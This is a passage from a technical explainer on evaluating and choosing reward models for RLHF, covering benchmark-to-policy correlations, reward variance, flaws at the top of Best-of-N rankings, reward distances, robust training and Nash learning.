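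A benchmark can test something close to the first condition without a refit. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between the two groups exceeds the spread among the correct answers. The models with the highest overall scores scored from about 67 to 91 out of 100 on this part. The test doesn't change the training data, so it can't show whether extra copies in that data would have changed other scores.

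Effective sample size shows whether a changed ranking could be noise. Romance leads art by 0.033 when the shares are equal. If each win rate rests on the equivalent of 429 comparisons, as in the reweighted length data, its standard error is about 0.024, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.034, which is as large as the lead. At an effective size of 15, the figure for the flight policy that switched to 10% refunds, a refit can't establish whether the ranking depends on the measure, so the developer needs new comparisons.

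Agreement between weighted refits can also mislead, because the weights may not have affected either fit. Byrd and Lipton found that importance weights lose their influence when a network trains long enough to fit every label. Comparing early checkpoints as well as final ones would reveal this problem.

### How well average accuracy predicts a trained policy

Many developers skip such checks and choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark, which is a fixed mix of responses that someone else selected. For Best-of-N sampling this works fairly well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses from one language model on seven sets of tasks. The average quality of the picks correlated with the benchmark score at 0.87.

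Benchmark scores predicted policy quality less well in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same starting policy against each of 17 reward models. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, provided that they matched the policy in training prompts and came from the same line of language models. Results dropped significantly when the prompts differed, and more so when the reward model came from a different line. In these mismatched cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy at all. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself. Wen and colleagues also found a weaker link for PPO, with a rank correlation of 0.61 between accuracy and policy quality, compared with 0.75 for Best-of-N.

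Both studies scored policies automatically, whereas *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human votes. The team used each of nine reward models to select the winning and losing responses for training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with Direct Preference Optimization. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes. The best offline measures correlated at 0.77 with the resulting ratings. With nine models, the 95% interval around such a figure runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and the team had compared many measures, so 0.77 is probably optimistic. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. Four of the nine trained models were rated slightly lower than the original model, though the differences were within the margin of error.

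Razin and colleagues give one reason why no single ranking of reward models can suit every policy. Policy training learns from differences between the scores of responses that the policy actually writes. They measure these differences by the reward variance,

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}(r)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\big],$$

and prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as $\mathrm{Var}_\pi(r)^{-1/3}$. Suppose a reward model gives rebooking 1 and a refund 0. If a policy recommends rebooking half the time, the variance is 0.25. If it does so once in a thousand times, the variance is 0.001, and the lower bound on training time is about six times as high, other things being equal. The reward function and its accuracy are the same in both cases.

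They also prove that different policies need different reward models. In the proof, one reward model gives a high reward only to good response A, and the other only to good response B. A policy that almost never writes B learns quickly from the first and hardly at all from the second, and the reverse holds for a policy that almost never writes A. In experiments with four public reward models and several Pythia and Llama policies, the reward model that produced the largest true improvement also varied by policy.

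Neither high variance nor high accuracy is enough by itself to make a reward model effective. Of the four reward models, the one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it raised its own scores the most but didn't produce the largest true improvement. Squeezing the true reward's scores together without changing their order gave a perfectly accurate reward model, yet it improved the policy more slowly than reward models with about 65% accuracy on the policy's responses. These runs lasted only a few passes over the prompts, and inaccurate reward models are more likely to misdirect the policy over longer training.

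### The highest-ranked responses

Best-of-N sampling uses only the top of a reward model's ranking, so errors there matter far more than average accuracy suggests. Let $u$ be the quantile of a response's score among the responses to a prompt, and let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality at that quantile. The best of $N$ candidates has density $Nu^{N-1}$ at quantile $u$, so the expected quality of the pick is

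$$V(N)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

At $N=64$, 47% of the picks come from the top 1% of scores. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show that $V(N)$ can fall as $N$ grows only if $Q$ falls somewhere. They also bound the effect of a flaw confined to the top of the ranking. If quality lies between 0 and 1, a flaw in the top 0.1% of scores can change the average quality of the picks by at most 0.004 at $N=4$ but by up to 0.63 at $N=1{,}000$. A test at a small $N$ therefore can't establish that a result holds at a much larger one.

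Gui and colleagues looked for such flaws in data from Frick and colleagues, which has 32 responses to each prompt and automatic checks of correctness. In six of 65 combinations of reward model and task, the top-scoring responses were worse than average. All six involved writing code. With one reward model, InternLM2-7B, the highest-scoring of 32 programs was correct 17 percentage points less often than one chosen at random. Yet the same reward model had produced the third-best of the nine policies in the Chatbot Arena experiment, so how good it is depends on which responses it scores.

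Average ranking accuracy can also find these problems. The team used half of the data to choose a limit on $N$ and the other half to test whether the limit helped. The quality of the top-scoring responses identified the cases where it helped with an AUC of 0.983, and average ranking accuracy reached 0.972, a difference within the margin of error. (AUC is the chance that a measure ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) The top-scoring responses add information about the $N$ at which trouble starts. On the six failing combinations, limiting $N$ raised the share of correct answers by 9.2 percentage points.

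The most informative test pairs also depend on how hard a developer will optimise. Wen and colleagues found that for Best-of-N, accuracy on pairs of a middling and a poor response best predicted policy quality. For PPO, which moved the policy further, the best predictor was accuracy on pairs of a high-ranked and a middling response.

### Distances between reward functions

A developer could use EPIC, a distance that Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed, to summarize how much two refits differ in a single number. EPIC removes differences that can't affect the best policy, then computes $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two resulting rewards. For single responses to a prompt, the first step amounts to subtracting an average score for each prompt. Both the average and the correlation depend on a distribution over responses that the developer has to choose.

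In the length example, the distance between the true reward and the fitted slope of +0.40 can take any value from the minimum to the maximum.

| Responses used to calculate the distance | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths 2 and 4 | +1 | 0 |
| 75% from lengths 2 and 4, 25% from 6 and 8 | +0.25 | 0.61 |
| All four lengths equally | 0 | 0.71 |
| Lengths 6 and 8 | −1 | 1 |

STARC, a later family of distances by Joar Skalse and colleagues, also standardises the two rewards before comparing them, but lets the user choose how to measure their size and difference. An ordinary Euclidean norm gives every string the same weight, so it too assumes a distribution over responses. These distances are therefore useful for comparing refits only if the developer reports the distribution along with the distance, and preferably tries more than one distribution.

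Measuring how far a reward model is from the true reward is a separate difficulty. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that developers usually train a reward model because they don't know the true reward. Comparing two refits with each other doesn't require knowing it.

### Reporting a range or planning for the worst case

If the checks show that a result depends on the measure, the simplest response is to report the range of results. For a ranking, this means stating the shares at which the order changes. For a trained policy, it means training against two or three of the refits and reporting how much the outputs differ. Reporting the range does not commit the developer to one measure, but someone still has to choose a reward model to deploy.

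Distributionally robust training makes that choice by preparing for the worst. The developer specifies a set $\mathcal{C}$ of plausible comparison distributions and looks for the reward function whose largest loss over the set is smallest:

$$\min_r\;\max_{C\in\mathcal{C}}\;\mathbb{E}_C[\ell_r].$$

Suppose the short pairs in the length example could make up anything from 25% to 75% of the target. In the worst case, the slope of +0.40 has an average divergence from the true preferences of 0.56. The robust slope of 0 lowers this to 0.33. But with a slope of 0, the reward doesn't depend on length, and the model does worse than one with a slope of +0.40 if the target is the 75/25 mix.

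This pessimism grows with the size of the set. In the three-topic example, where romance and art split the rest equally, a developer could choose the topic whose lowest Borda score is highest. If food's share is between 30% and 50%, that topic is romance, whose lowest score is 0.50. If food's share can be anything from 0 to 100%, romance and art can each fall to 0.40, but food only to 0.45. The developer would then choose food, even though it doesn't have the highest score at any share in that range.

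Robust training on the logistic loss has another weakness, because the loss includes disagreement among annotators. If annotators split evenly on one kind of pair, that kind has a loss of at least 0.69 however good the model is, and robust training may fit other pairs less well by focusing on it, for no benefit. A developer with repeated labels can first subtract an estimate of the disagreement from the loss.

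Looking at the worst case may be more useful for evaluation than for training. Frick and colleagues tried different ways of combining each reward model's accuracy on six kinds of prompt. Scores near the weakest category predicted the human votes better than average or best scores, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from only nine reward models.

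### Comparing responses without a score

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which predicts, for any two responses, the share of annotators who prefer the first. If the preference model can represent any set of preferences, it can match each pair's true share without fitting any other pair worse. The comparison distribution then no longer determines which pairs the model fits at the expense of others, just as when a reward model is correctly specified.

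The argument applies to an ideal model. Munos and colleagues add that with limited data or an approximate model, predictions can still depend on the data distribution, because their accuracy depends on how many similar comparisons the data contain. A preference model whose only input is the difference in length would fit the same compromise as the slope in the length example. No preference model can learn how refunds compare with rebooking from data that contain no such pairs.

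Nash learning turns these predictions into a policy. It looks for

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi'),$$

the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. For a fixed list of responses and no KL penalty, the solution is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. In the three-topic example it is 40% romance, 20% art and 40% food. Annotators prefer none of the three topics to this mixture more than half the time. The calculation doesn't involve candidate shares. The same percentages appeared as the boundaries between rankings, because candidates in exactly this mix would give all three topics a Borda score of 0.5.

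The lottery also changes gradually as the population changes. In one of Munos and colleagues' examples, three groups of nearly equal size have conflicting preferences. A slight change in the groups' sizes makes a reward-maximising policy switch entirely from one response to another, while the lottery's probabilities shift by a few percentage points.

Exact copies share the original's probability in a maximal lottery, but the approximate duplicates that Halpern and colleagues warn about can change the lottery however close they are to the original. Suppose someone adds a food description that does exactly as well as the original against romance and art, but that 50.1% of annotators prefer to the original. The new description takes all of food's 40% and the original drops to zero, and the same would happen if only 50.001% preferred it. Food's total stays the same, so only the choice of wording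 changes in this case.

Practical versions of Nash learning bring back a different kind of base measure. Munos and colleagues penalise both players for moving away from a reference policy, partly because the preference model is likely to be more accurate near it. They prove that the penalised game has a unique solution, but it depends on the reference policy. Ranking responses also takes more work without scores, since 32 candidates need only 32 scores but form 496 pairs. On a summarisation task, a large language model preferred the best Nash policy's summaries to those of a standard RLHF policy 60% of the time. The two policies relied on different learned models, and Munos and colleagues don't treat the result as proof that Nash learning is better.
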